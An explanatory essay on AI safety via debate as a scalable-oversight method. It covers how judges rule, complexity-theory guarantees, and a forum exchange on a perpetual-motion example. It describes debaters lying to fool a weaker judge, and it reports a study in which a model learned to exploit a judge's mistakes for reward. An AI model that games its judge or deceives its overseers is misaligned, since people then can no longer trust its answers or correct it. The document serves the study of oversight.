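# Whether the judge of an AI debate must understand both sides

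## How a debate is judged, and what understanding would add

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI debaters argue about the answer to a question before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks a winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and it has since become one of the main ideas in scalable oversight, the field that studies how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

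The proposal starts by ranking tasks by difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as sorting images, and the system imitates the person. A person cannot perform others but can recognise when they go well; the proposal's example is a robot doing a backflip. Answers with flaws too subtle for a person to spot are harder still to judge. One could train a system to point out flaws, but its criticism may be wrong in a way the person cannot see, and so may any objection to that criticism. In a debate, two systems exchange such objections until they reach something the judge can decide.

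### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and one debater's win is the other's loss.

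The judge also needs to know what counts as winning. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

The last step makes the game zero-sum, and the method depends on this. Rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest would not work, because nobody has a definition of honesty precise enough to base rewards on, and the two systems could agree on a consistent false story. The judge relies on Alice (the usual name for the first debater) having a reason to expose Bob's false claims. The zero-sum game does not force anyone to lie, because Alice and Bob choose their own answers, unlike a barrister, who has to argue the side that hired them. Experiments usually remove this choice and assign one debater the wrong answer, because researchers want to see whether that debater can win.

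The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, a lying debater loses to an opponent who exposes the lie, and training moves both debaters away from lying. "AI Safety via Debate" expresses the hope that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing its own) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The paper supports the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, but treats it as empirical and expects that it might hold in some settings and fail in others. "Harder" here means harder in front of a particular judge. The judge's understanding therefore matters to the theory, because a sound refutation doesn't help a debater win if the judge can't follow it.

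### What the verdict is for

The judge's verdict is a training reward for the debaters, making the winner's behaviour a little more likely in future and the loser's a little less. Once training is over, the system can stop after step two and just give its answer, so the user never sees an argument. Even during training, people might read only a small share of the debates, since human time is expensive. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates.

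In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one model to play both roles in debates about mathematics problems, with one copy writing a solution and the other attacking it. A weaker model acted as judge, voting eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and did not have to rule on the reasoning. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers froze the judge, so nothing it read in one debate could improve its verdict in the next. Its verdicts still made a more reliable reward when the critic was present, as the solver was much slower to learn how to exploit the judge's mistakes than it was with the judge alone.

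Theoretical work also defines the goal this way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a set of rules as successful if every equilibrium of the resulting game leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. The definition doesn't include the judge's state of mind. A judge can do the job without remembering anything, as long as they pick the right debater every time. If they pick the wrong one, they train the system to give a wrong answer, however much they learned from the exchange.

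### Alaska or Bali

The 2018 paper gives an everyday example in which someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Given only the place names, the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The judge had not considered this and leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge returns to Bali.

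The judge felt able to decide at each of these points but was missing something each time, so the judge's confidence is a bad signal for stopping. The debate ends when the debater who is behind does not believe that another statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns. If Alice has no answer to the expedited passport, the judge concludes that there is no good answer, and that conclusion is only as reliable as Alice's search for one. The judge's opinion should also settle by the end of the debate. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for it after each statement. If every new statement still reverses it at the end, the method is not working.

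The judge in this story hears very little about either place. Nobody mentions that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, or that it is currently February. Nobody mentions Hawaii, which is warm, needs no passport for an American, and may well be better than both. If Alice tried to switch to Hawaii on her second turn, she would deserve to lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to her original answer. A mediocre answer can therefore win a single debate, but the hope is that answers improve over many debates. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Bob can beat every suboptimal opening by naming somewhere better, and Alice learns that she wins only by opening with the best place.

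Irving and colleagues picture the full reason for an answer as a tree containing every point, every reply to it and every reply to the reply. The tree is far too large to show anyone. A debate follows one path through it, and if both debaters are strong, the result on that path is evidence about the whole tree. They compare this with Go, where the right first move depends on an enormous number of possible continuations, yet a novice can watch one game between experts, count the score and get some evidence about which opening was better. To keep the debate on one path, the rules let a debater win by refuting only one of the opponent's arguments. Competitive debating between people instead penalises speakers for leaving arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues suspect that human judges may find their rule unintuitive, and may hold on to an emotionally convincing point after the debater who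 made it has been caught misleading them on a lesser one.

They acknowledge that sticking to one line like this is "unnatural in a human discussion", since people learn as they argue and change their positions. In the debate game, a debater who changes position has conceded. Debaters learn only between debates, from the reward.

### Four meanings of being understood

Understanding a position, in a reasonably demanding sense, means being able to restate the case for it, say why that case holds or fails, and apply it to a new question. In a debate, the question "did they understand each other?" has at least four readings, depending on which people and how much material it refers to.

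On one reading, the question is only whether each debater understands the other's case. The design nearly guarantees this, because the same model usually plays both sides. Irving and colleagues also consider letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which they say would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute." A debater can know exactly how its opponent is cheating and still be unable to show it to the judge.

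The other readings concern the judge. At a minimum, the judge must be able to assess the decisive claim, the narrow point on which the debaters still disagree at the end. In the vacation question, this is something like whether an expedited passport would arrive before the flight. Assessing such a claim requires little of the judge, though people can still get it wrong. One worry in the 2018 paper is that Bob's argument may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not, and people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

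A judge might also understand the winning case well enough to explain why Bali is a good choice for this traveller and work out whether it would still be one in August. Or the judge might understand both cases well enough to say what was attractive in the losing one and where it failed. This is probably closest to what people want when they complain that nobody in an argument is listening.

A judge can assess the decisive claim without understanding either case. In an example from the 2018 paper, Alice and Bob debate a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and Bob says the lemma is fine. The judge does not know most of the words in the lemma, so the debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference. Its premises are that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint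 of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Its conclusion is that the free functor is unique. Alice accepts the three premises and denies the conclusion.

Someone who has no idea what a functor is can see that Alice is wrong, because the conclusion would follow just as well with nonsense words in place of the technical ones. Bob wins, because Alice committed to this line being the first mistake and cannot move her objection to another. The judge has ruled correctly without being able to say what the proof proves, why it works, what Alice might have had in mind, or what the result would imply for a related problem.

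The example is also a bit uncomfortable. Left adjoints are unique only up to isomorphism, and the judge cannot tell whether that matters here. The judge has to trust that one of the debaters would have raised it if it did. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy and list some of the reasons themselves. People may be bad at checking logical statements full of unfamiliar words, and a debater might slip in an invalid step that looks valid. Irving and colleagues also worry about concepts that people use all the time but cannot formalise. A judge cannot swap such concepts for nonsense words and check the form of the argument, so assessing the decisive claim might take a good part of the understanding that the functor judge did without.

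How much the four readings differ therefore seems to depend on the subject. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has written that the theory does not require the kind of understanding of each other's positions that people usually aim for when they disagree. Even if he is right, a judge might need to understand much of the winning case to rule on the decisive claim.

### What experiments compare debate with

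A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the candidate answers and chooses without help. This shows how much the judge already knew. Carro and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), get the same baseline by having each judge answer before the debate as well as after it.

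The other standard comparison is consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced. A single adviser argues for one answer, the judge can usually ask questions, and nobody argues back. The experimenters assign the adviser the correct answer half of the time. Consultancy stands in for the most familiar way of training AI systems with human feedback, where a person rates one system's output without hearing any objection to it. A judge who believes every consultant will therefore be right half of the time, and there is some evidence that judges drift toward doing so. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed with consultants more often as the consultants became stronger, which made the verdicts worse.

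In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge hears a second side, and that side can answer the first. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the effects of these two differences with a setup called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a speech for each answer, side by side, but neither adviser responds to the other. If debate does better than double consultancy, the gain comes from refutation, and if it doesn't, the judge mainly needed to hear both cases.

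These comparisons usually measure how often the judge is right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls this naive and proposes measuring how much more reward a debater earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. This fits the purpose of the verdict better, since the reward shapes the system. But neither measure would distinguish a judge who understood the whole proof from the one who only noticed that Alice had accepted three premises and denied what followed from them.

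## Counting primes and checking a circuit

The judge in the functor dispute has a counterpart in complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues keep the two debaters but use a computer program with limited time as the judge, and ask which questions such a debate would settle correctly. Because the judge is a program, we can count exactly how much work it has to do.

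### What a judge with limited time can settle

A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Sorting a list of names is one example. A problem belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. Fitting two hundred talks into twelve rooms may take an enormous search, but a finished timetable is easy to check for clashes.

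PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it must reuse that memory for an exponentially long time. Irving and colleagues' examples include simulating a physical system for an exponential number of steps, as long as a description of its state stays small; playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns; and counting a vast collection of things when it is easy to check whether something belongs in it.

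Call the judge's program H. It runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. If H has to answer a question q alone, it can only handle problems in P. If Alice may show it a proposed solution x, it can handle NP, because the answer is yes exactly when there is some x for which H(q, x) = 1. In a debate with two turns Bob replies with y, and Alice wins if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y. Longer debates keep alternating:

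∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

The sign ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The formula is true if Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a next statement after each of Bob's replies, so that H declares her the winner whatever Bob says.

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many turns gives the right answer. Their proof takes two lines. They start from the textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating formula like this one, then read each "there is" as a move by Alice and each "for every" as a move by Bob.

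Go has the same form. Claiming that Black wins from some position means claiming that Black has a move such that, for every reply by White, Black has a further move, and so on to the end of the game. Two players can debate the claim by playing the position out while the judge enforces the rules and counts the score. Irving and colleagues treat AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, as a debate system with the rules of Go as its judge. The scoring rules contain no strategy, yet training on game results produced superhuman play, which they take as a reason for confidence in debate.

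They call the theorem an analogy and don't expect any system that people can train to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude from it that, at least in theory, a weak judge need not limit the systems.

### Twenty-six primes

Counting primes is one of the examples in the 2018 paper. In a small version, Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add, and can tell whether a single small number is prime, but won't test a hundred of them. At each step Alice splits the disputed range in two and says how many primes each half contains. These two counts must add up to the one she gave for the range she split. Bob then picks the half whose count he says is wrong.

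| Split | Disputed range | Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–100 | 26 | 1–50: 15, 51–100: 11 | 15 and 10 | 51–100 |
| 2 | 51–100 | 11 | 51–75: 6, 76–100: 5 | 6 and 4 | 76–100 |
| 3 | 76–100 | 5 | 76–88: 2, 89–100: 3 | 2 and 2 | 89–100 |
| 4 | 89–100 | 3 | 89–94: 1, 95–100: 2 | 1 and 1 | 95–100 |
| 5 | 95–100 | 2 | 95–97: 1, 98–100: 1 | 1 and 0 | 98–100 |
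| 6 | 98–100 | 1 | 98–99: 1, 100: 0 | 0 and 0 | 98–99 |
| 7 | 98–99 | 1 | 98: 0, 99: 1 | 0 and 0 | 99 |

Alice's total is one too high, so at every split at least one of her two numbers has to be wrong. She can choose which half to put the extra prime in, but she can't get rid of it. After seven splits she is left claiming that 99 is prime. It is 9 × 11, so Bob wins.

The judge has done seven small additions and one division. Nobody has shown the judge a list of primes or explained how to count them, and the judge could not say how many there are up to 200. The number of splits grows slowly with the size of the range. A range up to a million needs 20 splits, and one covering all numbers of up to 300 digits needs about 1,000. The additions would be tedious, but the judge could still settle the dispute with one primality test at the end.

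However, the judge knows only that Alice said something false about 99. Suppose she had started with the correct total of 25 and then carelessly split it into 14 and 11. Bob could have followed the extra prime down through the upper half and won, and the judge would have rejected the right answer. Alice's defeat is evidence against her total only if she would have split a correct total correctly. The theorem assumes this by requiring optimal play, but the judge can't check from the transcript whether the play was optimal.

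### Debaters who have to do the work

Optimal play is also very demanding for Alice and Bob. To tell which half contains the lie, Bob has to know the true count in each half. For numbers of up to 300 digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10¹⁵⁰ steps. The 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) drops this assumption for the honest debater. If solving a task takes T steps with nobody to convince, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps to solve it and win the debate, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of questions that people must answer stays fixed however large T becomes. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have to work within modest limits.

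Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgment as a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. The debaters have learned to predict its answers, while the judge puts questions to actual people. The black box is also why they need two debaters. In long-established protocols called interactive proofs, a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Those protocols need the exact code of the procedure that defines a correct answer, and nobody has the code for human judgment. The classic theorems become false when the computation includes a black box, but they recover much of the protocols' power by making two provers compete.

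In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this single-step check cross-examination, a term that debate researchers also use for questioning a separate copy of a debater. Their motivating example is a long legal contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. Asking a lawyer to read every draft that a model produces in training would be far too expensive. With a single-step check, the lawyer would read a fixed number of sentences, whatever the length of the contract.

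People also disagree with each other, so a second protocol lets the black box give different answers to the same question. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, she states the probability that a randomly chosen person would see such a flaw. If she says three quarters and Bob objects, the debate stops and the judge asks a sample of people. If the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters, Alice wins.

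The guarantee holds only if small errors in these probabilities can't change the final answer much. An average over many people meets this condition, but whether an odd number of them said yes does not. When the condition holds, the honest debater wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate raises the odds.

The fixed number can still be large. With the constants in the published proof, settling one objection in a task whose sensitivity constant is 1 would take about 20 million human answers. A practical version would presumably need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a number small enough to collect.

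The weaker assumption about computing power also means debate can settle fewer questions. The 2024 guarantees cover tasks whose full working a patient person could check by reading all of it. Nobody knows how to count the primes of up to 300 digits with working short enough to read, so the guarantees don't cover a debate about that count.

### Twenty-three bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, in the question and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays well.

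They work with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each take two bits and output one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Suppose Alice says that a circuit outputs 0 on some input and Bob says that it outputs 1. Alice writes down a value for every gate. Bob names one gate whose value he says does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates. The judge then reads Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs, which takes three more bits. If the gate's value does not follow from its inputs, Bob wins. He also wins by pointing to the last gate if Alice has written a 1 there, since she has conceded that the circuit outputs 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

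If the circuit outputs 0, Alice writes down the true values and Bob has no wrong gate to point to. If it outputs 1, a table that is correct at every gate would end in 1, so a table that ends in 0 must contain at least one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. Bob can find that gate by running the circuit himself. The judge needs log₂(size) + 3 bits. For a circuit with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, that makes 23, which covers the 20 bits that identify Bob's chosen gate and at most three of the more than a million bits Alice wrote.

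The debaters could also walk down from the last gate one level at a time, as Alice and Bob walked down to 99. The judge would then read one bit per level plus one for the input at the bottom, or up to 1,025 bits if the same circuit is 1,024 levels deep. For a deep circuit, the single-step check therefore requires the judge to read far fewer bits.

The main theorem of the 2026 paper applies the single-step check to the judge. It covers any debate that a polynomial-time judge could decide by reading it through. Because that judge's deliberation is a computation, a circuit can carry it out. After Alice and Bob hold their debate, Alice writes out, gate by gate, what a judge who read everything would conclude. Bob points to a gate, and the real judge checks it without having to follow the debate. The number of bits the judge reads is the logarithm of the circuit's size, plus three. Brown-Cohen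 and colleagues conclude that everything debate can decide efficiently needs only O(log n) bits of reading for a question n bits long, meaning some constant multiple of log n. The converse also holds, so the problems debate can decide with that much reading are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed table of extra information for each question length.

No judge can do much better, because one who reads k bits, choosing each based on those already read, can reach at most 2ᵏ different places. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge needs at least log₂ n readings, and choosing places at random saves at most three. For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of about 20 readings, which is the minimum. The upper bound depends on the judge's circuit, and would be 43 readings for a circuit with n² gates.

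Their measure leaves out what the judge has to know beforehand. Someone checking gate 700,000 must know what type of gate it is and which two gates feed into it. A computer looks this up, but a person would need to have already accepted the rules by which each step follows from earlier ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they leave open whether debates between real language models would need so little reading.

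### How many questions reach a person

In the prime debate Bob could always tell which half was wrong. If he couldn't count primes, he might choose a half by tossing a coin. Whenever a false claim is split, at least one half is false, so each toss gives him at least an even chance of choosing a false half. After seven splits he has at least a 1 in 128 chance of still being on a false claim. If they held the debate several hundred times, he would almost certainly catch Alice. With 300-digit numbers he would have no realistic chance.

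*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds a protocol on a better-informed version of this guessing. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If she is wrong about the majority, she has wrongly counted at least one sixth of all the papers as support. Bob picks one paper at random from her two thirds and has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one she miscounted. If she had said that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules therefore let Bob win immediately by showing that Alice's breakdown is too sensitive to small errors.

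Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, the fractional block sensitivity. For the two-thirds majority, ρ is 4. For a claim that needs all n of its subclaims to be true, ρ is n, so a long proof, in which every line must hold, is close to the worst case. Bob's chance of reaching a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ at each level, or 1/ρᵈ after d levels, and then a person answers one question about the claim at the bottom. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 debates, with one human question each, would catch a lie with 99% probability. If each claim breaks into 99 subclaims, checking everything at the bottom would take 970,299 questions. In general, the protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ log n debates.

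They also prove that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs on the order of ρᵈ questions, so none can do fundamentally better. But this bound counts both the questions that Bob answers by predicting what people would say and those that the judge puts to real people, so it doesn't determine how many questions people must answer. Li and colleagues point out that the 2024 protocol needs people to answer only one, provided that the debaters can work through the entire tree of subclaims.

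The new protocol also requires less of Bob, who no longer has to know which of Alice's subclaims is false. Li and colleagues say he only has to understand the structure of her argument well enough to sample the subclaims that matter. In the 2018 theorem, both debaters knew everything. The difference matters in practice because finding the flaw in an argument can take far more computing than making it, a problem that has also come up in debates between people.

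### Keeping the data secret

A judge who learns only that 99 isn't prime may remind readers of a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic protocol that convinces someone a claim is true without revealing anything else. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* whether people could check AI systems this way. For example, an employer may need to know that someone is fit to work at heights without seeing the medical records an AI system used to draft the assessment. A company may want evidence that an AI-designed drug binds to its target while the designer keeps the molecule's structure secret.

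In both cases a correct answer depends on something outside the computation, a physician's judgment or a laboratory test, which Chiesa and colleagues treat as a black box. They show that zero knowledge is then impossible in general, even if the checker has plenty of time. In the laboratory case, their argument uses a table in which each row is a possible molecule, each column is a test, and a zero means that the molecule passed. Alice claims to know a molecule that passes every test, a row of zeros. The entries behave like coin tosses and there are exponentially many rows, so nobody can find such a row by trial and error.

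Suppose some protocol lets Alice convince a checker without revealing the molecule. A cheat could choose any row, pretend that it contains only zeros, and otherwise do exactly what an honest Alice would do. Unless the checker looks up that row, it sees exactly what it would see in the honest case, so it accepts the lie. A reliable checker therefore has to look up the row, which requires knowing which molecule it is.

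A second debater doesn't help. If both debaters know the molecule, the dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, Chiesa and colleagues treat Bob and the judge as one checker, and the same argument applies. Together, Bob and the judge must be able to recover the secret, although the result doesn't show which of them learns it.

They get round the problem by having the black box sign its answers. The laboratory attaches a digital signature to each result, which anyone can verify but only the laboratory can produce. Alice keeps the signed results secret and uses standard zero-knowledge methods to prove that she holds a record in which every signature is valid and every test came out as she says. Checking such a record doesn't involve the laboratory, so the impossibility result no longer applies. The method requires a signer who signs only genuine answers and keeps the signing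 key private, but it doesn't require an honest opponent.

Learning the hidden data is different from understanding the argument. A company could obtain the structure of the molecule without knowing why it binds to its target, and an employer could know how physicians decide who can work at heights without seeing anyone's records. The judge of the million-gate circuit can look up any value Alice wrote and still not know what the circuit is for. The impossibility result limits what a debate can keep secret, but it doesn't prevent a judge from ruling correctly without understanding either side.

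### What has to hold for the theorems to apply

Alice's careless split of 25 into 14 and 11 showed what happens without optimal play, and training might not produce optimal players. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that it is premature to conclude from the PSPACE theorem that people could supervise systems able to solve PSPACE problems, and that the study of scalable oversight should centre on learning. The theorem shows that a winning honest strategy exists, but it does not guarantee that two models rewarded for winning will find it. Chen, Kalai and Xi add, in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), that debate needs two models with the right incentives and equal computing ability, and that one of them must be telling the truth. They doubt that these conditions are realistic, so they look for protocols with a single prover.

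The judge must also be right about the final step. 99 looks like a prime, and a judge who takes it for one gives Alice the win, however well Bob played the seven splits. The debate theorems don't model this mistake, because they define correctness by human judgments. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead assumes that a person may carry out a check wrongly. Its setting has one adviser and no opponent, and the person accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a person carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, the paper's formula guarantees only a 60% chance that a true claim survives ten checks. The paper also finds that, for the same total effort, many small checks can work better than one large one if each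 small check is sufficiently easier.

Finally, the debaters need claims they can state exactly. "There are two primes between 76 and 88" means the same to Alice, Bob and the judge, and it is either true or false. In an argument about physics, a debater can shift between two senses of a word, and none of these protocols has a rule against it. The 2024 paper replaces the vague question of whether a caffeine study has a clear methodological flaw with the exact question of what share of people would say it does. The theorem then applies, but the answer is only as good as those people's opinions. To give useful opinions, they still need to know something about how researchers run trials, even when the debate narrows everything down to this one question.

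## A perpetual-motion machine argued before a judge who does not know what energy is

Claims about physics are harder to state exactly than claims about primes. A commenter called bhauth used a claim about physics to argue that debate would fail, and Shah replied in the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), a forum post dated 20 August 2024 that summarised their team's research.

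The post discusses debate as a form of "amplified oversight". Google DeepMind aims to supervise an AI system in a way that is "as close as possible to that of a human with complete understanding" of the system's reasons. Debate should lead a judge who understands much less to the verdict that human would reach.

bhauth began with a doubt about arguments in general. People and neural networks both have a feel for what is likely, and a hunch that something is improbable can be more accurate than any argument its owner could give. A debater who has to win by argument may therefore be weaker than the same network answering freely. Shah strongly agreed that this was a challenge and said his team was working on the theory of it. bhauth's other worry was about claims that something is common or rare, which can be too expensive to check by sampling. Shah was less convinced by this one. To show that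 snow is rare in Africa, he replied, he would cite weather data or the fact that most of Africa is near the equator, and would not visit random places to look for snow. bhauth then offered a harder case.

### The box and the boss

An inventor shows a boss a large box that supposedly produces electricity forever. The boss thinks it works, and a critic has to argue against the inventor in front of the boss. She says that perpetual-motion machines are known to be impossible, but the boss has never heard of them or the reasoning behind this. The inventor plugs something in, the box does produce a little electricity, and the boss finds this very convincing.

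bhauth had been reading about doubly-efficient debate and took it to mean that the debaters would draw examples from all possible machines and check whether any of them ran forever. The inventor would point to the sun and then to other stars, which have kept going for as long as anyone can tell. The boss has no concept that would separate a star from a perpetual-motion machine, and nobody can wait for the sun to burn out. Shah replied that under this protocol the two would argue about what the boss would conclude after thinking for a long time.

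He saw several ways for the critic to win. Without using any physics, she can at least point out that a little electricity today is weak evidence of electricity forever, so the boss should take seriously the possibility that the box will stop. Because the debaters are copies of one AI with the same information, she hopefully knows how the inventor is fooling the boss and can explain it. She can also cross-examine the inventor, which roughly means putting a new question to a copy with no memory of the debate, and show that in other contexts he agrees such machines are impossible.

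Shah also gave two cases where these replies would fail. If the inventor sincerely believes the box works, so does his copy, and the debate will not correct either of them. Shah considers this outside the scope of debate, which should produce the best answer the AI's knowledge allows, even if that answer is false. The replies also fail if both debaters know from theory that the box is impossible but neither can find the particular error in the inventor's argument, because the critic then has no trick to expose.

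### Four claims and one dispute

The reply that Shah developed furthest was recursion. He would split the critic's case into four claims:

1. Energy cannot be created or destroyed, and can only change form.
2. Electricity is a form of energy.
3. The box has no infinite source of energy.
4. If the first three claims are true, the box cannot produce infinite electricity.

The inventor says which of these claims he disputes. The debaters then sample one of the disputed claims and argue only about that one, and the boss ignores the others when deciding who wins.

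Sampling rewards a debater for disputing only false claims. Suppose the critic had included one false claim among the four. If the inventor disputed only that claim, the debate would be certain to turn to it. If he disputed all four, the debate would turn to it one time in four, and otherwise he would be attacking a true claim. In the box example all four claims are supposed to be true, so the critic should win whichever one is sampled.

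How much physics the boss needs depends on which claim the inventor disputes. If it is claim 3, the argument might come down to whether there is a battery under the floor of the box, which the boss can check by looking. The boss can check claim 4 the same way as the functor inference, by replacing the technical words with nonsense. If flurb never appears or vanishes, zib is a kind of flurb, and the box has no endless supply of flurb, then the box can't give out endless zib. But "endless zib" could mean zib given out forever or an infinite amount of zib, and these are different. A box whose output halves every day would never stop, yet it would give out less than two days' worth of its initial output in total. A boss who checks only the form of the argument depends on one of the debaters to notice the difference.

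Claim 1 is the hardest, and Shah split it again into five claims. The first four are that scientists have tested the principle many times, that the evidence for it outweighs the evidence against it, that scientists overwhelmingly agree on it, and that it has theoretical support. The fifth is that all this justifies high confidence. If the inventor disputes the weight of the evidence, he has to name some evidence on his side, perhaps a wheel that turned for a year in a workshop. The argument might then depend on whether a visitor found a motor in the wheel. Shah thought such a debate would plausibly reach something fairly concrete quite quickly.

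By the end, the boss has correctly rejected the box and knows something about a wheel, but couldn't say what energy is or why it is conserved. Shah presented this as intended, describing the point of debate as "good oversight of claims without giving the judge an understanding of those claims".

### "What is energy?"

bhauth thought that the splitting would break down before it reached anything the boss could test. Getting from a practical number of experiments to a general conclusion about machines takes abstractions such as potential energy, entropy (roughly, how far energy has spread out into forms that can do no work) and Noether's theorem, which derives the conservation of energy from the fact that the laws of physics don't change over time. Without them, somebody would have to consider every type of machine separately.

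An experiment shows how serious this objection is. The boss drops a one-kilogram weight from a height of five metres. Before the drop, mass times height times 9.8 gives 49. Just before the weight lands, its speed is about 9.9 metres per second, and half its mass times its speed squared gives 49 again. The boss can do this with a calculator, without knowing what the number stands for. But the result is about one falling weight, and the inventor can say that his box works differently. To apply the result to the box, the boss would need the idea of a single quantity that weights, batteries and magnets all have, which the boss lacks.

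Shah agreed that the general conclusion needs the abstractions, but did not see why this mattered, since the boss doesn't have to understand undisputed claims. bhauth replied by stipulating that the boss cannot understand the concepts. If the boss hears claim 1 and asks "What is energy?", nobody can explain it in a way the boss can follow. bhauth also ruled out appeals to authority, which removes the scientific consensus from Shah's list. The box stands in for questions on which an AI system might know things that no authority the judge trusts has accepted, so a debater would have no such authority to cite.

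bhauth added that claim 1 is false as stated, because of E = mc². A nuclear reactor turns a little mass into energy, so the claim holds only if mass counts as energy too. The critic can say this at the start, but a debater who changes position in the middle of a debate concedes, and a more careful version of the claim contains one more concept that the boss lacks. Shah did not take up this point.

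The argument may also have to be longer, because the doubly-efficient protocol covers only arguments that a person could check in full. Shah and colleagues wanted the honest debater's work to depend instead on the length of an argument that an AI can judge, but they had not managed this by August 2024. A physicist can dismiss the box in one sentence. If the same argument takes a million steps for someone who lacks the concepts, the boss may need to check only one step, but the critic has to be able to produce all of them.

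### Any concept, given enough time

Shah answered the question about energy by doubting that a debate would ever face such a judge. He said that debate can scale without limit only under a universality assumption, which rules out concepts that the judge can never understand. He would not worry much if the assumption were false, because he did not expect a gap so large that the judge could not understand the debaters' concepts even with unlimited time and explanation. He also wanted to "bootstrap" alignment to keep that gap relatively small.

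bhauth was surprised. Arguments between people already fail for this reason, bhauth wrote, and there is such a gap every 35 IQ points or so. bhauth gave no evidence for the figure and concluded that the two had probably found their main disagreement. Shah replied that unlimited time and explanation had been central to his claim, and that disagreements between people are far more limited.

*Towards formalizing universality* gives a more exact version of the assumption. The essay asks whether large enough teams of people could carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works even though people fundamentally can't understand it. It calls a question-answering system universal if it is better informed than any simpler computation, and defines "better informed" from the point of view of some observer. If 𝔼 stands for the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for those of the debate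 and 𝔼² for those of the computation, then the debate dominates if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. X might be the number of days, up to a thousand, that the box will keep running. If the debate's estimate is 30 days and the neural network's own estimate is 400, an observer who knows both should expect about 30.

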